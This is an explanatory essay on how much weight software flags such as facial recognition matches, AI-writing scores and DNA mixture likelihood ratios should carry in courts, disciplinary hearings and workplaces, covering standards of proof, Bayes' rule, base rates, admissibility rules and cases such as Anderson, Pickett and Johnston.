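# How Much Weight an AI Flag Should Carry as Evidence in Courts, Disciplinary Hearings and Workplaces

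## What a flag is and how tribunals weigh evidence

A flag is a software output that marks a person, document or event as suspect. It can be an alert, such as a notice to police that street microphones have detected a gunshot, or a score, such as the percentage of a student's essay that a machine probably wrote. It can also be a match statistic from DNA software, which expresses how strongly a crime-scene sample points to a particular suspect. Police forces, universities and employers use these systems because they can sift far more material than people can. Somebody then has to decide what to do about the person flagged. An adjudication is a ruling by a court, disciplinary body or employer on whether that person did what they are accused of.

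All of these systems sometimes flag innocent people. How much a flag proves therefore depends partly on how often it is wrong and partly on how sure the tribunal has to be before it acts. The statistical error rate and the legal standard of proof can be hard to combine. Courts developed their rules of evidence for human witnesses and, later, for laboratory scientists. Most universities and employers have no formal rules of evidence.

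In a check-fraud case in Florence, Kentucky, a facial recognition search led to a man's jailing. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) recounts the case from the later lawsuit. On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank and left when the teller refused. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security camera through facial recognition software, which compares a face with stored photographs and returns likely candidates. It returned two men. One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Nebraska resident whose old booking photo was in the database; the other had a Facebook profile. Kilmer settled on Osorio and, the lawsuit alleges, checked nothing further.

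Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the suit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A judge at this stage takes the plaintiff's account as true, so no court has yet established what Kilmer checked. No tribunal ever found against Osorio, who was jailed before any adjudication, at a point where the law requires comparatively little evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition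 in recent years.

### Four uses of a flag

Whether the Kentucky match was good enough depends on what it was for. Police can use a match as a lead to investigate. According to the complaint, the Florence department's own policy allowed only this use. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) likewise provides that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. Leads can be useful even if most of them are wrong, provided that someone checks each one before acting against the person it identifies.

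Using the flag to justify a stop, a search or an arrest is different, because a mistake then harms the person flagged. The decision is often quick and one-sided. A judge who approves an arrest warrant usually sees only what the officer has sworn to, and can't weigh the flag against facts the officer leaves out. An officer who believes the software may not think to mention its weak points. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges such omissions in the case of a man whom police arrested on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. It says the warrant application left out the poor quality of the image fed into the system, a license-plate search that placed the man's vehicles outside the county around the time of the incident, and the implausibility of someone from Fort Myers being a "regular" at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. These are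 one side's claims.

At a trial or hearing, a party may offer the flag as evidence, and the tribunal must decide whether it can consider it. Evidence that a tribunal can consider may still be too weak to prove a case. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes an example that didn't involve software, *In re As.H.* Three young men robbed a woman on a Washington street. About a month later she picked suspects out of photographs, and at the trial of one of them, a juvenile, she put her certainty at "seven or eight" on a scale of ten. There was no other evidence, and the trial court found him guilty. In 2004 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed, by two to one. The majority found that her evidence was not sufficient on its own to support a finding of guilt.

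Much of the trouble with flags arises when people switch between these uses without noticing. For example, a police department might buy a system to generate leads, then a year later arrest someone based solely on one of those leads.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof states how sure the decision-maker must be. American law has several standards of increasing strictness. In general, the more severely the government intrudes on a person's liberty, the more proof it needs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) explains. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports a survey in which 124 judges expressed each standard as a percentage, and the last column of the table gives the average of their answers.

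| Standard | What it requires | Where it applies | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, beyond a hunch, that reasonably warrant the intrusion | Police stops; pat-downs for weapons | 42% |
| Probable cause | A "fair probability" of crime | Arrests; search warrants | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More probable than not | Most civil suits; facts that affect a criminal sentence | 54% |
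| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Termination of parental rights; many state fraud cases; some pretrial detention | 73% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The fact-finder is firmly convinced | Criminal convictions | 90% |

Civil commitment, the confinement of a mentally ill person against their will, also requires clear and convincing evidence under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Addington v. Texas*.

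The percentages should be read with some caution because the judges were a convenience sample, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in the form at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. They also disagreed most about the standards that govern police work. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 22.5 points for reasonable suspicion and 16.6 for probable cause, against 5.4 for preponderance and 7.0 for reasonable doubt. Two judges could therefore disagree about whether the same alert made the same stop legal simply because they attach different percentages to the same standard.

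The average for probable cause is also higher than the law requires. Probable cause can be below 50%, and the Supreme Court has declined to give it a percentage. In one case that the Congressional Research Service cites, an officer found cocaine in a car with three people in it, and nothing showed whose it was. The Court held that the officer had probable cause to arrest all three. If only one of them owned the cocaine, each had about a one-in-three chance of being the owner.

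A hunch meets none of these standards and does not justify a police stop. A software alert with no supporting evidence is hard to classify. It is specific, because it gives a time and a location or a face, but an officer who knows nothing about how the system produced it may be unable to say why it is better than a guess.

Standards of proof are usually lower outside the courts. University panels commonly decide on the preponderance of the evidence, which British institutions call the balance of probabilities, though some require stronger evidence in serious cases. Employers often need less. Under British unfair-dismissal law, an employer who dismisses someone for misconduct needs a genuine belief that it happened, held on reasonable grounds after a reasonable investigation, but does not have to prove it. In most of the United States employment is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone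 for no reason unless a contract or statute says otherwise. Someone can therefore lose their job over a flag too weak to justify a police pat-down.

### From a flag to a probability of guilt

Knowing how sure a tribunal must be is of little use without some idea of how sure a flag ought to make it. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. In the form given by Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the reference manual written for US federal judges, it reads:

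posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of guilt before anyone sees the flag, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of *j* to *k* are the same thing as a probability of *j* ÷ (*j* + *k*), so odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. DNA mixture programs report a likelihood ratio directly, and it can run to figures like 11.5 trillion. For a flag that is simply on or off, it comes from two error measures:

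likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate

Sensitivity is the share of guilty cases that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags.

A hypothetical cheating detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so its likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. A university uses it to screen 10,000 students, of whom 100 (1%) have cheated. The detector flags 90 of the cheats and 99 (1%) of the 9,900 honest students. Of the 189 students flagged and accused, 90 are guilty, or about 48%. Multiplying the prior odds of guilt, 1 to 99, by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives the same result, odds of 90 to 99.

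| Base rate | Prior odds | Guilty students flagged | Innocent students flagged | Posterior odds | Share of flagged students who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 90 | 99 | 90 to 99 | 48% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 450 | 95 | 90 to 19 | 83% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 900 | 90 | 90 to 9 | 91% |

Nothing about the detector changes from row to row. What changes is the base rate, the share of those screened who were guilty to begin with, and that alone takes the flag from just short of a preponderance to about where the surveyed judges put reasonable doubt. (Whether any tribunal should convict on a bare number, however high, is an old puzzle about purely statistical proof.)

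The base rate is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. A developer can measure sensitivity and false positives on cases whose answer is known, but nobody knows how many students really cheated. The right figure also depends on how the person came under scrutiny. Before the detector is run, cheating is much more likely if a lecturer picked out the essay because it reads nothing like the student's earlier work than if the university screens everyone. Searching a large database of face photographs is more like screening everyone. Almost everyone in the database was nowhere near the crime, so before any other evidence is considered, each person is very unlikely to be the culprit. A candidate who lives several states away should be considered even less likely.

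The strength of a flag depends on the detector's sensitivity as well as its false-positive rate. Kaye and Stern note that low sensitivity weakens a positive result. If the invented detector caught only 10% of cheats while still flagging 1% of honest students, its likelihood ratio would fall from 90 to 10, and at a 1% base rate only about 9% of the flagged students would be guilty. Overall "accuracy" is an even worse guide than the false-positive rate alone. Kaye and Stern give the example of a home pregnancy test whose maker advertised it as 99.5% accurate because it made one error in 200 results. Only two of the 200 women were not pregnant, so the trial provided almost no information about false positives, the errors that matter most to someone facing an accusation.

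The same arithmetic shows why corroboration, meaning independent evidence that supports the same conclusion, is so valuable. At the 1% base rate, the flag leaves the odds at 90 to 99. Another piece of evidence with a modest likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to 900 to 99, a probability of about 90%. The odds multiply this way only if the new evidence is independent of the flag, and Kaye and Stern warn against casually assuming that it is. A second detector that wrongly flags the same kinds of innocent behavior as the first raises the odds by far less than its own likelihood ratio.

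### The transposed conditional

People who hear that a detector has a 1% false-positive rate very often conclude that a flagged person is 99% likely to be guilty. This mistake is called the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. The 1% is the probability that an innocent person is flagged, but the tribunal needs the probability that a flagged person is innocent, which is 52% in the example with a 1% base rate. The 99% figure would be right only if a little over half of the students had been cheating.

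This error is easy to make, and experts and judges make it as well as prosecutors. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025) discusses *McDaniel v. Brown*, a 2010 Supreme Court case. A DNA analyst had testified that an unrelated person had a one in three million chance of matching the sample. Prompted by the prosecution, the analyst then accepted this figure as the probability that the defendant was not the source. The Court called this "faulty reasoning" but did not decide whether the testimony had made the trial unfair. No federal court has excluded a match probability merely because jurors might misread it in this way. Judges have instead relied on having the figure explained, and some courts have reversed convictions where lawyers or experts explained it wrongly.

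Kaye calls the opposite error the defendant's fallacy. Suppose one person in a million would match, and the city has 3.6 million people. Defense counsel points out that three or four people there would match, and concludes that the match does nothing to incriminate the client. Counsel is treating every resident as an equally likely suspect, when there is usually other evidence against the client. In terms of odds, counsel has set the prior at the lowest available value and then ignored the likelihood ratio, whereas the prosecutor's fallacy is to ignore the prior.

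### Rules on hearing and challenging evidence

Admissibility is whether a tribunal may consider a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much the evidence should count once admitted. In a jury trial, the judge decides admissibility and the jurors decide weight. Before admitting expert evidence in a US federal court, the judge must find it more likely than not that the method is reliable, as the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) explains. A judge with doubts about a flagging system can be tempted to skip this step and leave the jury to discount the output, but cross-examination and opposing experts come after the reliability finding and do not replace it. University panels and managers typically don't screen evidence this way. The same people who hear about the flag decide how much it should count, so if they misunderstand its error rate, the mistake directly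 affects their decision.

US courts have used two main tests for scientific evidence. The Frye standard comes from a 1923 decision that excluded polygraph results, and asks whether the relevant scientists generally accept the method. A judge applying it could more or less count heads. In 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a suit over an anti-nausea drug and birth defects, the Supreme Court rejected general acceptance as the sole test in federal courts and told judges to assess reliability for themselves. It listed five factors:

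- whether anyone can test the method, or has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its use
- how widely scientists accept it

None of the five is decisive. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in dissent that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists", and it does ask a lot of them. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the Daubert standard, which requires the party offering an expert to show that the opinion rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A 2023 amendment makes clear that the expert must not overstate what those methods support. Some states keep the Frye standard. The difference could matter for a new kind of flag, since users can come to accept a method before anyone has measured its error rate well. A proposed Rule 707 would extend the Rule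 702 test to machine output, but the responsible committee sent it back for further study in June 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing that a party offers to prove what it asserts. If a neighbor told an officer that she saw the defendant run away, the officer generally cannot repeat this in court to prove that the defendant ran, because the defense cannot question the neighbor through the officer. The rule has many exceptions, including routine business records and public records, and an expert may rely on material that would otherwise be hearsay. The federal definition covers only assertions by a person, so courts have often held that output a machine generates without human input is not hearsay. The rule does apply to an analyst's written report interpreting that output, because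 the report is a person's statement. Disciplinary panels and employers are usually free to accept hearsay and give it whatever weight they think fit.

The right to confront witnesses is narrower than the hearsay rule but harder to get around. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to face the witnesses against them, which in practice means cross-examining them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* in 2004, the right has centered on testimonial statements, those made to establish facts for a prosecution. If the person who made such a statement does not testify, the prosecution generally cannot use it to prove what it asserts, unless that person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to question them. This holds even if the statement falls under a hearsay exception or a judge considers it reliable. Whether a program's output counts as anyone's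 testimony is contested. The right does not apply in civil suits, university hearings or workplace dismissals, where a person's chance to question whoever is responsible for a flag depends on other law, a contract or the institution's own procedures.

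## DNA mixture software in criminal trials

DNA mixture software calculates a likelihood ratio for the claim that one particular person contributed to a sample containing several people's DNA. The name for the technique is probabilistic genotyping. (A genotype is a person's genetic makeup, or here the small part of it that a laboratory measures.)

Three programs appear repeatedly in American case law. Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, sells TrueAllele, which its founder Mark Perlin invented. STRmix, the leading competitor, comes from a New Zealand government research institute. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, and used it in thousands of prosecutions before giving it up.

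### From a swab to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories look at a standard set of locations in the genome, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats and the number of repeats varies between people. Everyone inherits one version, or allele, of each locus from each parent, and laboratories name an allele by its number of repeats. Someone who inherited 12 repeats from one parent and 14 from the other is a 12,14 at that locus.

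The laboratory copies the loci millions of times and sorts the copies by length, which produces a chart with a peak for each allele. A taller peak generally means more DNA. A sample from one person has at most two alleles at a locus, and an analyst can sometimes compare it with a suspect's profile by eye. A mixture has more, and the chart doesn't show which alleles came from the same person. *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), a federal appeals decision on TrueAllele, gives the example of three alleles at one locus. They could come from two people, if one left only a single allele, or from three people who left one each.

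Small samples are harder to interpret. The copying process creates "stutter", false peaks beside the real ones. An allele can also go undetected because there was too little DNA (drop-out), or a stray fragment can add one that was not in the sample (drop-in). It may be impossible to tell how many people contributed.

Suppose a locus has peaks at 12, 14, 15 and 17, and two people contributed. There are three ways to divide four alleles into pairs, and either person could have either pair, so there are six combinations even without drop-out or drop-in. If the 12 and 14 peaks are three times as tall as the other two, the most likely explanation is that one person left most of the DNA and has alleles 12 and 14, while the other has 15 and 17. For each combination, a probabilistic genotyping program predicts what the peaks should look like, compares the prediction with the real chart, and assigns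 a weight according to the fit. With four contributors and twenty or so loci, there are too many combinations to try them all, so TrueAllele and STRmix sample them at random, concentrating on those that fit well.

The program then compares the result with how common the suspect's alleles are:

likelihood ratio at a locus = probability of the suspect's pair after seeing the data ÷ probability of that pair before

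The "before" figure is the share of the population with that pair. If 15 and 17 each account for 10% of alleles in the population, then 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2%, of people have the pair 15,17. Suppose the suspect has this pair, and the program gives a 90% probability that the minor contributor does too. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.02, or 45. (By Bayes' rule, this equals the probability of the data if the suspect contributed divided by the probability of the data if an unrelated person did.) If the data were uninformative, the probability would stay at 2% and the ratio would be 1. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute.

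The program multiplies the ratios for the separate loci together. Eight loci like this one would give 45 to the eighth power, or about 17 trillion. Ratios in the trillions are therefore ordinary when the data are good.

Analysts tell TrueAllele how many people contributed DNA, set parameters for how much it has degraded, and decide how many times to run the program. The number of contributors is often a judgment call. Five alleles at one locus suggest at least three people, but four people who share alleles can look like three. In a 2025 New York State case, the defense objected to how the medical examiner's office had estimated this number, and prosecutors answered that the objection concerned the weight of the evidence.

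Somebody also has to choose the two hypotheses. The usual alternative is that an unknown, unrelated person left the DNA. Hausman, Pollock and colleagues (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society*, a brief by defense lawyers' organizations, point out that the laboratory typically picks this alternative, which may not be what the defendant contends. The choice can greatly change the ratio. In the invented example, a full brother of the suspect has about a 30% chance of also having the 15,17 genotype, compared with 2% for a stranger. If the alternative is that the brother left the DNA, the ratio at that locus falls from 45 to about 3.2, and the combined ratio for eight such loci falls from 17 trillion to about 11,000.

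### A ratio of 11.5 trillion

In October 2019, Pennsylvania police searched a bedroom and found a handgun in a bag, along with two loaded magazines and Hunter Anderson's ID. Anderson was in the room. The state crime laboratory found several people's DNA on the gun but could not say whether any of it was his. Cybergenetics ran the laboratory's data through TrueAllele as a four-person mixture and reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion, comparing Anderson with "another Caucasian" as a contributor.

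Anderson asked the trial court to exclude this evidence. After a two-day hearing with testimony from Perlin and two defense experts, Brann (2023) ruled in *United States v. Anderson* that the evidence met the Daubert standard. Anderson then pleaded guilty to unlawful possession of a firearm, keeping the right to appeal the ruling, and received 78 months in prison. In March 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states, upheld the ruling in an opinion by Bove, who wrote that TrueAllele "is reliable enough."

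In *United States of America v. Daniel Gissantaner*, the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had excluded STRmix results. Sutton (2021) treated disputes about the program's accuracy as matters for cross-examination, and the Third Circuit largely followed that opinion. Bove treated most of Anderson's objections the same way, but no jury ever heard the cross-examination because Anderson had pleaded guilty. A defendant who loses a ruling on admissibility has a strong reason to plead guilty, so that ruling may often be the last time anyone looks closely at a program's output.

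The government offered two error rates. A 2014 study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic laboratory found a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. Perlin put the rate for human analysts at 2% to 6%. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, Perlin estimated a rate of 1 in 146 trillion.

The error rate of 1 in 146 trillion comes from the program's model and could not have been observed, since only about eight billion people are alive. The rate should be tiny for a sound mathematical reason, and Cybergenetics (2023) relied on a proof of this in another case. If the suspect did not contribute DNA, a correctly calculated likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 across all possible results. If more than 1 in 11.5 trillion non-contributors scored 11.5 trillion or higher, those scores alone would push the average above 1. High ratios must therefore be very rare among non-contributors if the program models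 the data correctly and the data are what the laboratory thinks they are, but the proof can't establish either condition.

The number of profiles tested limits how low a false-match rate a test can establish. The government offered Anderson's lawyers a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 other people's DNA profiles to compare with the gun mixture. If they had tested every profile and found no false match, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the false-match rate was below about 1 in 9,000.

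The government also produced 42 validation studies, which test the program on mixtures whose contributors the researchers know. Eight had gone through peer review, and Perlin had co-written seven of those. Bove thought his involvement "of little consequence", because the reviewers were anonymous and independent. But peer reviewers usually judge a manuscript without repeating the experiments. In its final 2024 report on DNA mixtures, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, still expressed concern about the lack of public data for outside assessment of these programs. Bove acknowledged this concern and held that Daubert does not require additional outside review.

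Cybergenetics had also run five programs by other developers on the same data. Bove wrote that each gave a ratio "similar" to TrueAllele's. Perlin has since published the figures in the Forensic Magazine article *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*.

| Program | Likelihood ratio for Anderson |
|---|---|
| likeLTD, version 5.5 | 1.71 thousand |
| Lab Retriever | 2.30 thousand |
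| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD, version 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

"Similar" overstates the agreement between these ratios. The highest is about ten billion times the lowest, and two versions of the same program differ by a factor of about 1.5 billion. The spread has an innocent explanation, since the three lowest ratios come from programs that ignore peak heights and so discard much of the information. Perlin calls the two highest-scoring outside programs the most powerful, and these broadly agree with TrueAllele. The results from all six programs also point toward Anderson, which is good evidence that TrueAllele did not produce a match out of nothing.

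How much the spread matters depends on the other evidence. Anderson's ID was in the bag with the gun. If a juror started from even odds that his DNA was on the gun, a ratio of 1,710 would raise the probability to 99.9%, and a ratio of 11.5 trillion would add less than 0.1 percentage points. If almost nothing else had connected him with the gun and the juror had started from odds of one to a million, a ratio of 1,710 would leave the probability under 0.2%, while 11.5 trillion would make it a near certainty.

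The wording of the result could also mislead. Perlin described a match with Anderson as "11.5 trillion times more probable than a coincidental match". A juror could easily take this to mean odds of 11.5 trillion to one that the DNA is Anderson's, which is the transposed conditional again. Hausman and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which two-thirds of lay participants read a likelihood ratio as a probability of guilt, and a 2025 experiment in which explaining the ratio did not improve understanding. Courts can respond by restricting what the expert says. Under the New York State courts' *7.21 DNA Evidence*, part of a guide to the state's evidence rules, an expert on a mixture too complex to separate may give the ratio but may not testify that a person contributed.

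### The dispute over source code

Anderson's lawyers wanted to see TrueAllele's source code, the text its programmers wrote, which Cybergenetics keeps as a trade secret. A defense expert testified that software averages about six errors per thousand lines. At that rate, TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines would contain around a thousand errors, though most might not affect a likelihood ratio.

Bove refused to order disclosure. The question under Daubert was whether the defense could test the program, and it could, because it had the algorithm, the computer, the profiles, and a log of past changes and bug fixes. It could also have used the other programs' public code for comparison. One of its experts had seen TrueAllele's code in an earlier case, under a court order restricting what he could reveal, and did not identify a particular flaw at Anderson's hearing. The defense never asked for that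 order to be relaxed. Bove called the request "a fishing expedition" and added that prosecutors' ordinary duties to disclose evidence, which are separate from Daubert, still protect defendants.

Five years earlier, a state court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same program. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) arose from a shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Conventional analysis had linked Pickett to a ski mask that police found along the route of the chase. TrueAllele also linked him to a revolver. When the defense asked for the source code, Cybergenetics offered an inspection in which the expert would work under video surveillance, take only handwritten notes, and accept an automatic $1,000,000 penalty for any breach. The company later relaxed some terms but kept most. Pickett's expert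 replied that nobody could properly examine the code without being able to run it.

The court ordered access to the code and its development records under a protective order, a court order that limits who can see the material and how they can use it. A defendant must first show a particular need, and the judge weighs four things:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
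- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- anything else particular to the case

Pickett met this test. The court sent the case back so that the trial judge could decide, with the code available, whether TrueAllele was reliable. It did not itself find the software unreliable.

The two courts applied different law. New Jersey used the Frye standard for criminal cases, TrueAllele was new to its courts, and the state gives defendants unusually broad access to evidence before trial. The courts also disagreed about which fields had to accept the program. The New Jersey Appellate Division included computer science. The Third Circuit considered only forensic identification, reasoning that nearly every science now uses software and that a broader rule would put no obvious limit on which fields had to agree. A drawback of the narrower approach is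 that forensic geneticists may know little about finding software bugs.

What outsiders had found in other programs influenced the New Jersey judges. FST's code dropped a locus from the calculation when the frequencies of certain alleles added up to more than 0.97. The program's published descriptions did not mention this step, and the program did not notify users when it happened. The court concluded that this made the software overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Some suggested that the programmers had added the step after the validation study, in which case the study tested a somewhat different program from the one analysts used in court.

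For STRmix, the judges relied partly on two software engineering experts, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, who reported at least thirteen coding faults. They said that one fault affected sixty criminal cases and that analysts had to issue new likelihood ratios in twenty-four of them. They also argued that a program can give correct results on every sample in a validation study and still fail on a different kind of sample.

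Perlin argues that testing is a better way to find errors that matter than reading code, and told the New Jersey court that reading TrueAllele's code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. In Forensic Magazine, Perlin complains that Anderson's lawyers had every opportunity to run their own tests and ran none. STRmix's makers point to a federal ruling that described more than 90 peer-reviewed articles on the software and its principles.

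Perlin's argument is stronger on whether TrueAllele got one particular mixture badly wrong. Running independent programs on the same data checks this directly and takes far less work than reading 170,000 lines of code. But it might not reveal a hidden step like FST's, which could shift a ratio by too little for anyone to notice amid differences of ten billionfold. An expert can find such a step by comparing the code with the published method. Requiring a defendant to identify a specific flaw before seeing the code is also somewhat circular, although Anderson's expert was in a better position than most. A protective order with reasonable terms does the company little harm, and New Jersey's own attorney general conceded that disclosure would not prejudice the state.

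Giving the defense access to code does not necessarily lead a court to exclude the results. In March 2025, Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro*, refused to exclude results from two versions of STRmix. By Cybergenetics' own count in *Appellate Decisions* (2026), judges have admitted its TrueAllele software over challenges more than fifty times, and all nine appeals on the software's reliability have been decided in the company's favor. The *Pickett* appeal, which the defense won, concerned access to the code.

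Courts reached different results on FST even after its problems were discovered. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court held that a trial judge should not have admitted FST evidence without a Frye hearing, though it found the error harmless because the other evidence was strong. The court did not consider earlier rulings in FST's favor sufficient and wanted support from scientists "with no professional interest in its acceptance". The same year, in *United States v. Jones*, the federal appeals court in New York upheld a trial judge's decision to admit FST results. The law firm Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now Defunct DNA Testing Method* explains that the appeals court would have intervened only if the ruling had been "manifestly erroneous".

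New York also produced the leading decision on whether a defendant has a right to confront a DNA program. In *People v. Wakefield*, an intermediate appeals court held in 2019 that TrueAllele's output was testimonial, so the Sixth Amendment applied. The court held that Perlin had made the statement because he created the program, and that his testimony and cross-examination met the constitutional requirement. New York's highest court upheld the conviction in 2022 and agreed that the defendant had no right to the source code.

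This solution works well when the inventor comes to court, but it is less clear who should appear when a laboratory analyst runs a program that someone else wrote. Courts are stricter about the steps people perform. Law360's *Manslaughter Verdict Vacated Over DNA Analysts' Testimony* reports that a Massachusetts appeals court overturned a 2023 conviction because the DNA analysts who testified were substitutes relying on a colleague's work.

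### How a mix-up limits the ratio

The likelihood ratio that a program reports accounts only for the possibility that an innocent person matches by coincidence. An innocent person can also match because someone in the laboratory swapped two tubes, mislabeled a swab or let the suspect's reference sample contaminate the evidence. The suspect's DNA is then in the tube being tested, so even a program that works perfectly will report a strong match.

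Let *R* be the reported ratio and *m* the probability of a mistake that makes an innocent suspect match. Assume for simplicity that a true contributor always matches. An innocent suspect matches either through a mistake, with probability *m*, or through coincidence, with a probability of about 1 ÷ *R* if there was no mistake. The ratio that a tribunal should use is therefore

effective likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (*m* + (1 − *m*) ÷ *R*)

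Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 1 in 10,000. With *R* at 11.5 trillion, the coincidence term is negligible and the effective ratio is about 10,000, more than a billion times smaller than the reported ratio. The table applies the same formula to three of the ratios for Anderson's gun.

| Reported ratio | Effective ratio if mix-ups happen 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 time in 100,000 |
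|---|---|---|---|
| 1.71 thousand | 631 | 1,460 | 1,681 |
| 111 million | 1,000 | 9,999 | 99,910 |
| 11.5 trillion | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

With a laboratory error rate of 1 in 10,000, the gap between the lowest program's result and TrueAllele's shrinks from a factor of several billion to about seven. Much of the dispute over which program's figure in the trillions is correct then becomes irrelevant, and a better estimate of how often laboratories make mistakes would be more useful to a jury.

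A likelihood ratio of 10,000 is still strong evidence. If the prior odds are even, it gives a 99.99% probability that the defendant's DNA is in the mixture. But if there is almost no other evidence and the prior odds are one to a million, the probability is about 1%, whereas the reported ratio of 11.5 trillion would suggest that the matter was settled.

None of the checks in *Anderson* would have caught a sample mix-up. Cybergenetics ran TrueAllele five times and got consistent results, and the other five programs pointed the same way, but every run used the same laboratory data. To guard against this kind of mistake, someone has to retest the physical evidence and compare it with a fresh sample from the suspect, preferably in another laboratory. Anderson's lawyers did not challenge the state laboratory's handling of the samples in their Daubert motion, and Bove dismissed later doubts about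 it as speculation, which was reasonable on the record. But the 1 in 146 trillion that the court accepted as an error rate was only an estimate of the rate of coincidental matches.

Programs can also err in the defendant's favor, and prosecutors may then challenge the software. In a murder case in Washington, D.C., public defenders used TrueAllele and prosecutors tried to exclude it because of its error rates. Slides by Cybergenetics (2024) give the kind of figures that opponents cite. The program wrongly excluded 60% of true contributors who had supplied 1–5% of the DNA in a mixture, and 18% of those who had supplied 5–10%. The company calls this argument a fallacy because the percentages come from only a few genotypes and reduce each result to a yes or no. A yes-or-no count treats a ratio slightly below 1 the same as a ratio of one billionth, which is much stronger evidence of innocence.

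### Who left the DNA, and how

Even a perfect likelihood ratio only compares two accounts of whose DNA is in a sample. Forensic scientists separately assess what bodily material the DNA came from and what activity put it there. A high ratio does not justify similar confidence about the activity, but people easily assume it does. Peter Gill, a forensic geneticist, calls this mistake the association fallacy.

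Modern DNA tests are sensitive enough to make indirect transfer a serious problem. Hausman and colleagues review research showing that people leave DNA by touching things, and by sneezing or talking nearby. Someone can shake your hand, pick up a knife and leave your DNA on the handle. In one study, most samples on cotton fabric still gave full profiles after nine months. The person who left the most DNA on an object may not have been the last to touch it, and may never have touched it. A gun that spent time among Anderson's belongings could have picked up DNA from them even if Anderson never held it. However, the gun was in a bag with Anderson's ID, which is itself evidence of possession.

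*United States v. Johnston* is the clearest example of a court taking these limits seriously. Prosecutors accused Tyler Johnston of sexually abusing a child in his household. An Army laboratory examined a comforter from his bed. Johnston, Monica Johnston and two younger children slept in the bed every night, and the child in the case and a half-brother sometimes used it too. Six stains on the comforter were positive in preliminary tests for semen, and all six contained DNA from more than one person.

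The laboratory noted early on that a household of relatives would complicate the analysis. It asked for reference samples from all the children but never received them. STRmix has a feature for handling relatives, but this laboratory had not validated it. So the analyst compared the hypothesis that the DNA came from Johnston, Monica and the child with the hypothesis that it came from Monica and two unknown, unrelated people. For one stain, both hypotheses included an additional unknown person. The likelihood ratio for every stain was at least one quintillion (a million trillion).

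This enormous number came from a comparison with the possibility that two strangers had left DNA on the family's bedding, which neither side believed. The realistic alternatives involved the other children, who share many alleles with one another and with their parents, and the laboratory could not calculate a ratio for those alternatives.

In March 2025 the federal trial court in Brooklyn excluded the evidence. Hausman, Pollock and colleagues summarize three separate grounds in *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*. The results were unreliable under Daubert, given this laboratory's capabilities and what the government had failed to give it. They were also irrelevant, because no one disputed that the three people's DNA was on their own comforter. They would also have been unfairly prejudicial, because jurors would probably have taken the number as proof of abuse.

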